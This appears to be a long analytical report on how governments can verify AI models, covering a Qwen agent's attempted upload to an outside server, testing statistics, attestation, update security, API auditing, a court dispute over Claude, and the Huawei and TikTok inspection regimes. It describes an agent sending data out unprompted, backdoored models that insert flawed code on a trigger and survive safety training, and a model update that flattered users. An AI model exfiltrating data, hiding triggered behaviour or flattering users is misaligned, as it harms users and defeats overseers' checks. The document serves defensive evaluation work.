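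The jump to 92% is unsurprising because an option for saving a download practically requires an address to download from. If both sets of figures count all completions, watchlist hosts made up about an eighth of the addresses before the change and a quarter after it. In that case, most of the increase in watchlist hosts came from the option making the model write more addresses. The experiment shows which addresses the model tends to produce, but not how often it would contact them unprompted.

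### Competing explanations

Alibaba had not answered requests for comment from VentureBeat or The Register by October 27, according to Cornelißen. Outside researchers and developers responded within hours, and many were unimpressed. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, thought the finding was overblown and probably "a training artifact". Others argued that the model was testing its detection rule, as a human analyst might. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

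A model may send files to an outside server because of how it was trained. Developers train agents by having them practise on thousands of simulated computers and rewarding completed tasks. If Alibaba's simulated computers regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, a model trained on them might occasionally do the same elsewhere. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said the company had seen its own models pick up strange habits in training (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*).

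| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit left over from training | The upload held only a test string; Alibaba hosts were common in the completions | None so far, but nobody outside Alibaba has examined the training environments | A search of Alibaba's training records for the bucket's name |
| An attempt to test the detection rule | The task was about curl | The rule concerned downloading and running a file, and the model tried to upload one | Whether similar uploads occur in tasks unrelated to file transfers |
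| Behaviour that somebody trained in on purpose | The destination was in Beijing; the model examined the machine first | No collected information was in the upload; no direct evidence of intent | Records of who owned the bucket; whether attempts become more common, or carry real data, on machines with valuable files |

A habit from training looks the most likely of the three. It explains the pointless test string and the Alibaba address without assuming that anyone planned an unusually ineffective theft. Franzen requested the bucket after the announcement and got an error indicating that it did not exist. This is less conclusive than some critics hoped, because a deleted training bucket and a deleted collection point would give the same error.

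The most useful test outsiders could run themselves would be to compare Qwen with other models. The 64 addresses in Cohere's released material include Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders, so Qwen doesn't produce only Alibaba addresses. Cohere has not published the same test on American models, other Chinese models or its own. If American models occasionally tried to upload files to Amazon's cloud, the Qwen incident would look much more like a general fault of agents.

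Cohere published one trace of the original incident, which ends before the result of the upload command, and a script for repeating the follow-up experiment. The script only continues text and runs no commands. According to Сизов, one early sceptic who read the traces accepted that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses but found no sign of a backdoor. Cohere also has a commercial interest. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere competes with open-weight models such as Qwen, and Cohere's announcement called for governments to set conditions on where models come from.

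### How many tests rule out a rare leak

Suppose an inspector runs *n* independent sessions and sees no leak. If each session has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest leak rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A product that leaks no data in 10,000 test sessions could still have a true leak rate as high as 3 in 10,000 sessions. At that rate, a ministry whose staff start 200,000 sessions a day would have about 60 leaks a day.

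Now suppose that a leak needs a condition that occurs once in a million sessions, such as a particular combination of language, file type and date. The chance that 10,000 sessions include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. A 95% chance of catching the leak would take about three million sessions. A service with ten million sessions a week would meanwhile leak about ten times a week.

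The Qwen case is somewhat easier to test, but still expensive. At one event per 100,000 calls, an evaluator needs about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing one. If another model made 300,000 calls without an incident, its rate could still be as high as one in 100,000, so the test would not show that it was any safer than Qwen. If Cohere had seen exactly one event in 100,000 calls, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. Its estimate that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts is therefore rough.

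The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent and resemble real use. Running one prompt 10,000 times provides little evidence about how the model handles other prompts. If the behaviour appears only outside the laboratory, more laboratory sessions won't reveal it. Developers can also train models to behave differently on rare inputs, so an evaluator can't assume that a deliberate leak would be spread evenly over ordinary requests. Random testing is therefore well suited to finding common accidents, but not to finding something that a competent person has hidden.

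### Blocking connections instead

A ministry that runs a model on its own machines can avoid most of this statistical work by blocking outgoing connections. If the machine has no route out, an upload command fails no matter how often the model issues it. The inspector then has to check a firewall, which is much simpler than a model and behaves the same way each time. Cornelißen recommends blocking all outgoing traffic from agents by default, allowing only the destinations a task needs, and logging both blocked and successful attempts. He sees no acute problem for people who use the Qwen model only for chat, without tools.

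An agent without an internet connection can't search the web, install a missing code library or check today's exchange rate. Staff have to bring in security updates by hand, and some will be tempted to use an ordinary chatbot on their phones, which would put the ministry's secrets at greater risk than the connected agent did. Complete isolation makes sense for classified files, but an assistant that books trains needs a connection to do its job.

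A list of permitted destinations limits where an agent can send data, but it still leaves ways for data to leak. An agent allowed to reach a code-sharing site can usually publish there as well as read. Many customers of a cloud company store files under the same general address, so a rule that allows access to the ministry's own storage may also allow access to a stranger's. Even the system that looks up internet addresses can carry data out, because the name being looked up can contain part of a secret. Good rules therefore also have to restrict what the agent may send and to which account.

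Inspectors also need to test whether network blocks work. Bartlett (2026) writes in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can* that two of the fixes he tried "looked fine and did nothing". An inspector can easily find this kind of failure by running a program inside the agent's environment that tries to connect to an outside server, and checking whether it succeeds. The inspector will learn more about the firewall from a few dozen attempts by different methods than about the model from 10,000 sessions with no suspicious traffic.

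### What a remote server can prove about itself

Blocking outbound traffic doesn't work for a hosted model, because the request has to leave the customer's network for the model to answer it. The customer needs some other assurance about the server, such as remote attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a statement identifying the software the server is running.

The processor contains a secret key, and its manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. As the server starts, the hardware calculates a running hash of everything it loads. If *cᵢ* is the latest component, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together, the new value is

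mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

so a change to any component changes the final value. The customer's software sends the server a random number. The processor signs that number together with the final hash, which prevents the host from replaying an old statement. The customer's software checks the signature, compares the hash with that of an approved version, and encrypts its request so that only the attested server can read it.

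Apple has used this method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The user's device sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can examine it. If Apple added a program that copied users' requests, the software's hash would change, and users' devices would not send requests to servers running the new version unless Apple listed it in the log.

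Cohere sells businesses a comparable service called Model Vault. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes how the service uses confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the memory encrypted, to prevent both Cohere and the cloud company from reading prompts during processing. In September 2026 Cohere was planning to publish all the software that runs the service, so that independent auditors could check whether it records or leaks data. Without that software, an outsider can confirm that the server is running a particular version but has to trust Cohere about what that version does.

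Even with the code, attestation covers only the attested machine. If the software on it legitimately sends a query to a search company, the statement provides no information about that company's servers. Attestation also doesn't protect letters that pass through a contractor's ordinary server first.

The customer also has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere described TEE.fail, an attack using less than $1,000 of equipment connected to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel processors and could then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which stops most criminals but not a dishonest host or a government that can enter the building.

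Attestation would not have settled the Qwen question either. A server could prove that it was running exactly the weights Cohere tested, and the model would still issue an upload command on very rare calls. The proof also covers only one version of the software. Any change, including an urgent security fix, produces a new hash that someone must approve or reject.

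## Update mechanisms: whether the approved model is the one in use

An inspection covers only one version of a product, so Huang and colleagues designed their scoring method to be repeated when a project changes. AI products can change in more ways than most software, and many of those changes leave the product's name the same.

### What can change after approval

New weights replace the old ones when the developer trains the model further. The software that runs the model changes when a host installs a new version of vLLM or compresses the weights to save memory. The standing instructions, also called the system prompt, are ordinary text that an employee can rewrite in a minute. Safety filters and tools can change separately from all of these. Many services also use routing software that chooses which of several models answers each request, so a new routing rule can give users a different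 model even if none of the models has changed.

| What can change | Downloaded weights | Hosting by a third party | Developer's own app or API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The user | The host, which chooses the file to load | The developer |
| Running software | The user | The host | The developer |
| Standing instructions | The user | The host and the customer | The developer; API customers add their own |
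| Safety filters | The user | The host, and the customer if it adds any | The developer |
| Tools | The user, and whoever runs an outside tool | The customer, the host, and whoever runs an outside tool | The developer or API customer, and whoever runs an outside tool |
| Routing between models | The user | The host | The developer |

API customers can often request a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. If the developer keeps its word, this keeps the weights the same, but usually not the filters or server software. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse, although the company had not changed the models. One fault sent requests to servers meant for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic admitted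 that its own evaluations had not detected the problems users reported.

An inspector can check an update to ordinary software by re-examining only the lines of code that changed, but this doesn't work for a model's weights. Further training can change nearly all the numbers slightly, and nobody can interpret those changes by reading them. Models with similar weights can also behave differently, as the cheap removal of refusals from Zhipu's model showed. An approval can therefore cover only the version the evaluator tested, unless somebody produces evidence about the next one.

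### Harmful, withheld and silent updates

A harmful update, deliberate or accidental, makes an approved product worse or dangerous. The best-known deliberate case involved Orion, a network monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds. Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that builds Orion. Their software replaced one source file during the build, so SolarWinds' programmers did not see the back door in their own code. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it from March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, who went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December, after the attackers had stolen from the company.

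The well-known AI cases so far look more like carelessness or misconduct inside the company. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised and promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. But another update in July led to about 16 hours of antisemitic posts. xAI blamed old code that added instructions to Grok's requests, and removed the code. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders notice an official change, but doesn't let them check that the servers use only the published text.

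OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI afterwards said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, add tests for it, and let some users try new versions early. It had not announced this update, and it promised to announce even subtle ones in future.

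That made the GPT-4o change partly a silent update as well as a harmful one. A silent update keeps the product's name and reaches users without notice. Some are improvements, but a ministry that doesn't know about a change has no reason to repeat its tests. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the service was moving some emotional conversations to a different model. OpenAI then confirmed that it was testing these switches, which applied to individual messages, and said ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

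A withheld update is a repair that exists but doesn't reach the user. An attacker may be blocking it, the vendor may have stopped supplying the customer, or the customer may have switched updates off. This last cause is easy to overlook because switching updates off is also the simplest protection against harmful and silent ones. Customers using hosted models can have the opposite problem and lose the version they approved. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many people complained.

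### How secure update systems work

An updater normally contains the vendor's public key and rejects any file without a valid signature. If the vendor uses only one signing key, a thief who steals it can send anything to every customer. The Update Framework, a design that researchers published in 2010 and that several software distribution systems and carmakers have since adopted, divides the work among four kinds of key:

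1. The root key signs the list of all the other keys and can replace them. It stays on a device with no network connection.
2. The targets key signs the name, size and hash of each release.
3. The snapshot key signs a list of the current version numbers of the other signed lists, so an attacker can't combine old lists with new ones.
4. The timestamp key signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest. The statement expires soon, perhaps after a day.

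The updater stores the highest version number it has seen and rejects anything lower. Otherwise an attacker could send an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw. If no fresh timestamp arrives before the last one expires, the updater can warn that something is blocking its updates, but it can't detect that the vendor never published a fix.

The most important lists can also require several signatures. Suppose that five people hold root keys, any three must sign, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing three or more is

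10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key. But thefts often aren't independent. At LiteLLM, one forgotten key led the attacker to the tokens of two engineers, and those were enough to approve a release.

Refusing old versions also has a drawback, because returning to the previous version is sometimes the right fix, as it was for GPT-4o. A vendor can still do this by re-releasing the old file under a higher version number. An evaluator would then want to compare hashes instead of version numbers, since the "new" release may be one it has already approved.

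A public log protects against a vendor that sends one customer a special version. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a public list that it can add to but not alter. The log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole list. Proving that a release is among *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or 20 for a million releases. If the updater installs only logged releases, a version made for one ministry has to appear in the log, but someone still has to check the log and ask why that version is there.

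Together these measures can prove that a file came from the holders of the right keys, that it is the latest release, and that other customers could see it too. They don't check what the file contains. The SolarWinds update would have passed, because it came through the company's normal process and went to customers everywhere. A log would have helped investigators determine afterwards who had received which file, but it would not have revealed the problem in March 2020.

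### Noticing a change behind an API

A single hash comparison shows whether a downloaded model file has changed. Customers of a hosted model never receive the file, so without remote attestation they can only look for changes in the model's answers.

Suppose that the approved version answered 80% of a test's questions correctly and the ministry wants to detect a fall to 78%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The number of questions needed for each version is then

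n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / (0.80 − 0.78)² ≈ 6,500

A weekly check would take about 338,000 questions a year, or 6,500 per check, and would cover only the skill that the test measures. Asking both versions the same questions can greatly reduce that number. If 4% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 1,200 questions per check are enough. This works only if the ministry has kept the old version's answers, and it takes more questions if the model's answers to the same question vary.

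Scores can also mislead about what has changed. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from composites had fallen from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. Critics pointed out that the original test had contained only primes, and that both versions seemed mostly to be guessing, with the March version favouring "prime" and the June version "not prime". The model's ability may not have changed much, but its behaviour certainly had, and an evaluator who had approved the March version would have wanted to know about the change.

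Tests that examine the wording of replies need far fewer questions, because every reply contains many small choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for hosts that advertise one open-weight model but secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and uses it to score each reply. For every token (a word or part of one), the model gives a probability *q*, and −log *q* measures how surprising that token is. If *sₜ* is the surprise at position *t*, *Hₜ* the average surprise the model would expect there and *σₜ²* its variance, the score of a reply is

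z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

A reply from the advertised model usually scores near zero. A reply from another model may contain tokens to which the advertised model assigns very low probability, which raises the score.

Honest hosts also differ, for example in temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. The test therefore adjusts the temperature in its own calculation until the batch's scores centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which affect every reply, but leaves the few odd replies that a substitute model produces. The auditor raises an alarm if more replies score above 3 than the advertised model would plausibly produce under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. In the trials, this limit was five to eight replies out of 200.

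The table gives the chance that an auditor who sends 200 requests will catch a host that advertises Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but answers 10% of requests with something else.

| Model used instead | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 73% | 100% |
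| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The false alarm rate was below 1% for 23 of the 26 honest services and at most 6.9% for the other three. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Daily audits would cost under $60 a year in API charges and take at most 50 hours of processor time. At a 6.9% false alarm rate, they would produce about 25 false alarms a year, so it would be sensible for a ministry to repeat the test before accusing a provider.

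The test's worst result in the table is the most relevant to silent updates, which swap one release for another by the same developer. On long replies from the developer's platform, the test detected the previous release at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. Hosts that heavily compressed the weights also passed easily on short replies. One host openly adds its own standing instructions, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues separate that host from the ordinary honest ones, but a government evaluator might welcome the flag, because added instructions are a change it should know about.

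Earlier tests did much worse under these conditions. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each reply with replies generated from the auditor's own copy of the model. In TokenRhythm's trials, it never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests, though TokenRhythm had adapted it and calibrated it to tolerate a wide range of honest settings. The 2025 paper also warns that a dishonest host could recognise unusual test questions and send those to the real model, so both methods use requests that look ordinary.

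Both also require the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use them on GPT or Claude. For a closed model, the customer can save a large set of replies on the day of approval and compare later replies with them. A clear difference would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights, the instructions or a filter, or whether the change was for the worse.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

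In 2026, two American courts considered how much power a vendor keeps over a model it has delivered. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from its systems.

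At first, the Department based its case on the risk that Anthropic could control Claude remotely. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden back doors and of "drift", meaning that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On March 17, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Department's use of Claude before or during an operation.

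Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that once the Department has deployed a model inside a secure government network, the company has no back door or remote off switch and can't push undisclosed changes. It says the weights stay the same until the Department replaces them. Michael's declaration lists ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. The company answered that its engineers could access a deployed model only if the Department granted them access, and under the Department's supervision.

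The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats Anthropic's account as undisputed. It adds that the Department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before use, without Anthropic's supervision, and that Anthropic can't see the Department's prompts. The government had meanwhile changed its argument. Michael's March 24 declaration dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk in updates. By summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not its true concern. Lawfare's coverage of a July 30 hearing also mentions a concern about undisclosed restrictions built into the product.

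On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that many of the Department's other technology suppliers could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

In April, an appeals court in Washington reached a different result on a separate designation under another law, refusing to suspend it. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court noted that the Department relies on Anthropic for regular updates. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judges asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" it delivered them or their updates. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge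 Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

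The technical disagreement is narrower than the legal one. By the end, the government's argument no longer relied on a remote off switch, and Anthropic does train each new version that the Department receives. The remaining question was whether the Department's tests would catch a version that Anthropic had deliberately sabotaged. The district court noted that the official record did not explain why those tests would be inadequate.

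The Department could have based an argument on research that came partly from Anthropic. In 2024 the company's researchers and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and tests that never mentioned 2024 would not have revealed it. A poisoned update could therefore probably go undetected, but the same is true of any developer's update, including those from competitors that had accepted the Department's terms.

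Whether a developer can control a model remotely also depends on how the model is delivered. The Department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. It has a monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The ordinary commercial version has safeguards that can intervene, and in 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An office that uses Claude through Anthropic's own API can't rely on what Anthropic told the courts about secure military networks.

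To assess updates, evaluators could ask every supplier who can change the deployed system, whether the customer can refuse a change, and who tests it. Claude Gov would do well on all three. It would do less well on withheld updates, since any vendor can stop supplying new models after a dispute, and a customer with old weights would have to find better ones elsewhere.

### Testing every update without delaying repairs

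Repeating the whole evaluation for each new version is the safest rule in theory, but it can be too slow. CAISI took about five weeks to publish its results on GLM-5.3. If a developer released a new version every month, an evaluator working at that pace would always approve versions the developer had already replaced. Security fixes often can't wait that long either. A 2021 CISA directive gave US agencies two weeks by default to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already using.

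Letting urgent changes skip testing is also dangerous. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many customers had chosen to stay a version behind as a precaution, but that setting applied only to the program, not to the data files, which CrowdStrike had treated as routine. The company later began releasing such files in stages and let customers control when to install them.

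Quick tests can catch failures of this size, though not subtle ones. With 500 questions per version and the same error rates as before, an evaluator could reliably detect only a fall of seven or eight percentage points from a score of 80%. It therefore makes sense to decide how much testing an update needs from the part of the system it changes:

| Change | Before use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
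| Security repair to the running software | Signature check and a short automatic test | Fuller tests within days, with the old version ready in case of trouble |
| New standing instructions or filter | Approval by a second person and tests of behaviour | A log of the change and checks on a sample of replies |
| New tool or new recipient of data | A review of what it receives and what it can do | A recording of its network traffic |
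| New or further-trained weights | A full evaluation | Keep the old version available until the results are in |

Existing rules partly address this. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it separates what a company following it "shall" do from what it "should" do. Companies that run AI systems "shall" tell users before they update a model. Developers "shall" provide security fixes where possible and publish hashes of the components they pass on. The code says only that developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and "should" keep a log of changes to standing instructions. They can choose whether to share that log. The UK government also recommends that developers offer previews and versioned APIs, which would give a ministry time to test.

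The code does not define a "major" update. The EU AI Act comes closer by requiring a new assessment of high-risk systems after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar scheme for medical devices that use AI. The maker describes its future changes and the tests that each must pass. Once the agency has accepted the plan, changes within it need no new application.

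This works well for a device that reads X-rays, because the maker can specify which accuracy must not fall. It is harder for a general assistant, whose developer may not know months ahead what it will want to change. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a computing threshold to decide when a company that modifies another's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties, set at one third of the computing used for the original training. That may be a reasonable way to assign legal duties, but it would be a poor substitute for a plan when choosing which updates to test, since the change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 needed no training.

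Ministries that run a model from downloaded weights decide when to update it. Nobody can change the model remotely, and the old version remains available for as long as they keep the file. But they also have to maintain it themselves, which includes following security notices for vLLM and the other software around the model. Fixing a fault in the weights may require a new file of many gigabytes and a new evaluation. A ministry that approved DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and never updated it would have missed R1-0528, released that May, which resists hijacking better. A hash check would not reveal the missed update, because the file would still match the approved one.

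## How much access inspectors need: Huawei, TikTok and AI audits

Anyone who has a model's weights can check their hash, but inspectors usually need the vendor's help to find out what its code does or how its servers handle users' data. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and TikTok's owner ByteDance, have offered Western governments unusually deep access. British inspectors read Huawei's source code for years but could give only limited assurance about its products. The US government rejected ByteDance's offer.

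### The Huawei evaluation centre

Huawei makes equipment for telephone and broadband networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the products that British operators use. Huawei owns the laboratory, called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), but its staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. HCSEC had 38 staff at the end of 2018. Huawei's headquarters approved the building to hold all of the company's source code.

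An oversight board began publishing annual reports on the centre in 2015. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was his deputy. Since Huawei owned the laboratory, the board also had the accountants Ernst & Young check every year whether the staff could work independently of the company's headquarters. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* mentions only one minor fault from that audit. Huawei had sometimes missed its deadlines for answering the centre's requests, which were 12 weeks for hardware and 30 days for source code. Some AI developers release a new model version in less time than these deadlines allowed.

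In its first three reports, the board was satisfied that the arrangement sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 it lowered its verdict to "limited assurance", partly because Huawei had weak control over important software made by others, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The board kept that verdict in 2019 because Huawei had made no material progress. The centre had meanwhile evaluated 39 products in a year, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the operators.

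### Matching the code to the product

Inspectors read source code, but network equipment runs binaries, the files of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. A company could show inspectors harmless source code and build its product from something else. Binary equivalence is the check against this:

1. The inspector obtains the source code, along with the tools and settings that the company uses to build the product.
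2. The inspector builds the product from that source.
3. The inspector compares the result with the company's official release.
4. The inspector explains any differences. A compiler may write the date into the file, for example, which doesn't affect what the program does.
5. The inspector checks that the operators' equipment runs that same release.

In a well-run company this is fairly easy, because the same source and tools produce the same binary every time. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for that. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the virtual machines on which Huawei built its software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools were long out of support, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. The centre could not easily recreate many of the build set-ups.

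Huawei supplied four products for a trial. By early 2019 the centre could repeat the build of only one, a broadband product, and no British operator could install that version because their networks lacked other software versions it needed. The centre had not finished checking the other three. It agreed with the NCSC that redesigning Huawei's whole build process would be a better use of time. So eight years after the centre opened, nobody could be confident that its staff had been reading the code that ran in British networks.

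A perfect match would have shown that the inspectors had read the right code but, as the board pointed out, it would not have shown whether the code was any good.

### Seventy copies of one library

The centre also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station to see whether Huawei's improvements were working. It searched both versions for OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts network traffic. OpenSSL often handles data from untrusted sources, so keeping it up to date is important.

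| OpenSSL in the base station software | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, of 4 different releases | 6, of 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, of 14 releases | 17, of 3 releases |
| Fragments | From 10 releases | From the same 10 releases |

The later version was much tidier, but it still contained code that appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. Each copy of a library has to be fixed separately when a new flaw is found. An accurate bill of materials for the earlier version would have needed several hundred entries for OpenSSL alone.

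Huawei also relied on an old operating system from another company, in which all programs share the same memory. A flaw in one program could compromise every other program. Huawei had bought extended support from the maker, but this couldn't change the design. Huawei had its own replacement, but the NCSC did not yet have enough evidence to judge its quality.

Another finding shows why inspectors want both the source code and the binary. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of common functions, such as those that copy data in memory. In the binary for a public-facing part of the base station, the centre counted more than 5,000 direct calls to safe copying functions and more than 600 to unsafe ones. In the source code, it found lines that gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so anyone who missed those lines would have thought the programmers had followed the rules.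 The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

### What the board would and would not assure

The board's limited assurance covered only equipment already in British networks, and the board could give it only because the centre had come to understand the equipment's defects fairly well. The board advised that the risks of future products would be difficult to manage until Huawei fixed the underlying problems, and warned that a single good build would not restore its confidence. It described Huawei's promise to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering as a "proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

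The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. They were basic engineering mistakes, which many kinds of attacker could exploit. But this did not rule out back doors. Since the centre couldn't match the source code to the product, it could have missed one inserted during the build, which is how Russian intelligence put a back door in SolarWinds' Orion.

The NCSC took the bad findings as evidence that the arrangement was working. That is reasonable, since operators learned about hundreds of problems they would otherwise have missed. Inspection was much less successful at making Huawei improve. In 2016 the centre described many of the faults in the build process, and Huawei rejected its findings. The 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest. A year later the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021)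 noted progress on binary equivalence and on replacing an outdated component, but found "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected.

By then the government had decided the matter on other grounds. In July 2020 it ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips and design tools it relied on, and ministers said they could no longer be confident in the security of equipment made without them.

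### TikTok's offer to the US government

ByteDance proposed an arrangement with even more controls. The US government feared that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. In August 2022, after long negotiations, TikTok submitted its final draft of a national security agreement. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) describes the draft's main terms.

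A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would run the American service, and the government would approve its senior managers. Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would store American users' personal data. ByteDance could see this "protected" data only under limited procedures. It could still receive users' public posts and "excepted" data, such as business statistics and scrambled phone numbers used to route traffic.

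ByteDance would keep writing the code, including the recommendation engine that chooses videos, but Oracle would hold new code at its centres until it had reviewed it. TikTok testified to Maryland's legislature that Oracle would also compile the app and send it to the app stores. This largely avoids the problem that the inspectors in Banbury couldn't solve, because an inspector who builds the product doesn't need to prove that somebody else built it from the source code that was inspected.

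Several other outside firms would check the work of Oracle and the subsidiary. The government could stop the service, using what TikTok called a "kill switch", if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data. The government wanted to be able to do this whenever it judged that the risk justified it, but the draft did not allow that.

### Why the government called it unverifiable

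The government told TikTok in March 2023 that the proposal was not enough. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app removed from app stores, and TikTok sued. David Newman, a senior national security official at the Department of Justice, explained in a sworn declaration for the department (2024) why the government had not trusted the proposal.

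The size of TikTok's source code was part of the problem. ByteDance had put it at 2 billion lines in 2022, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take three years, even if nobody changed it. Newman wrote that ByteDance "regularly updates" the code but gave no rate of change.

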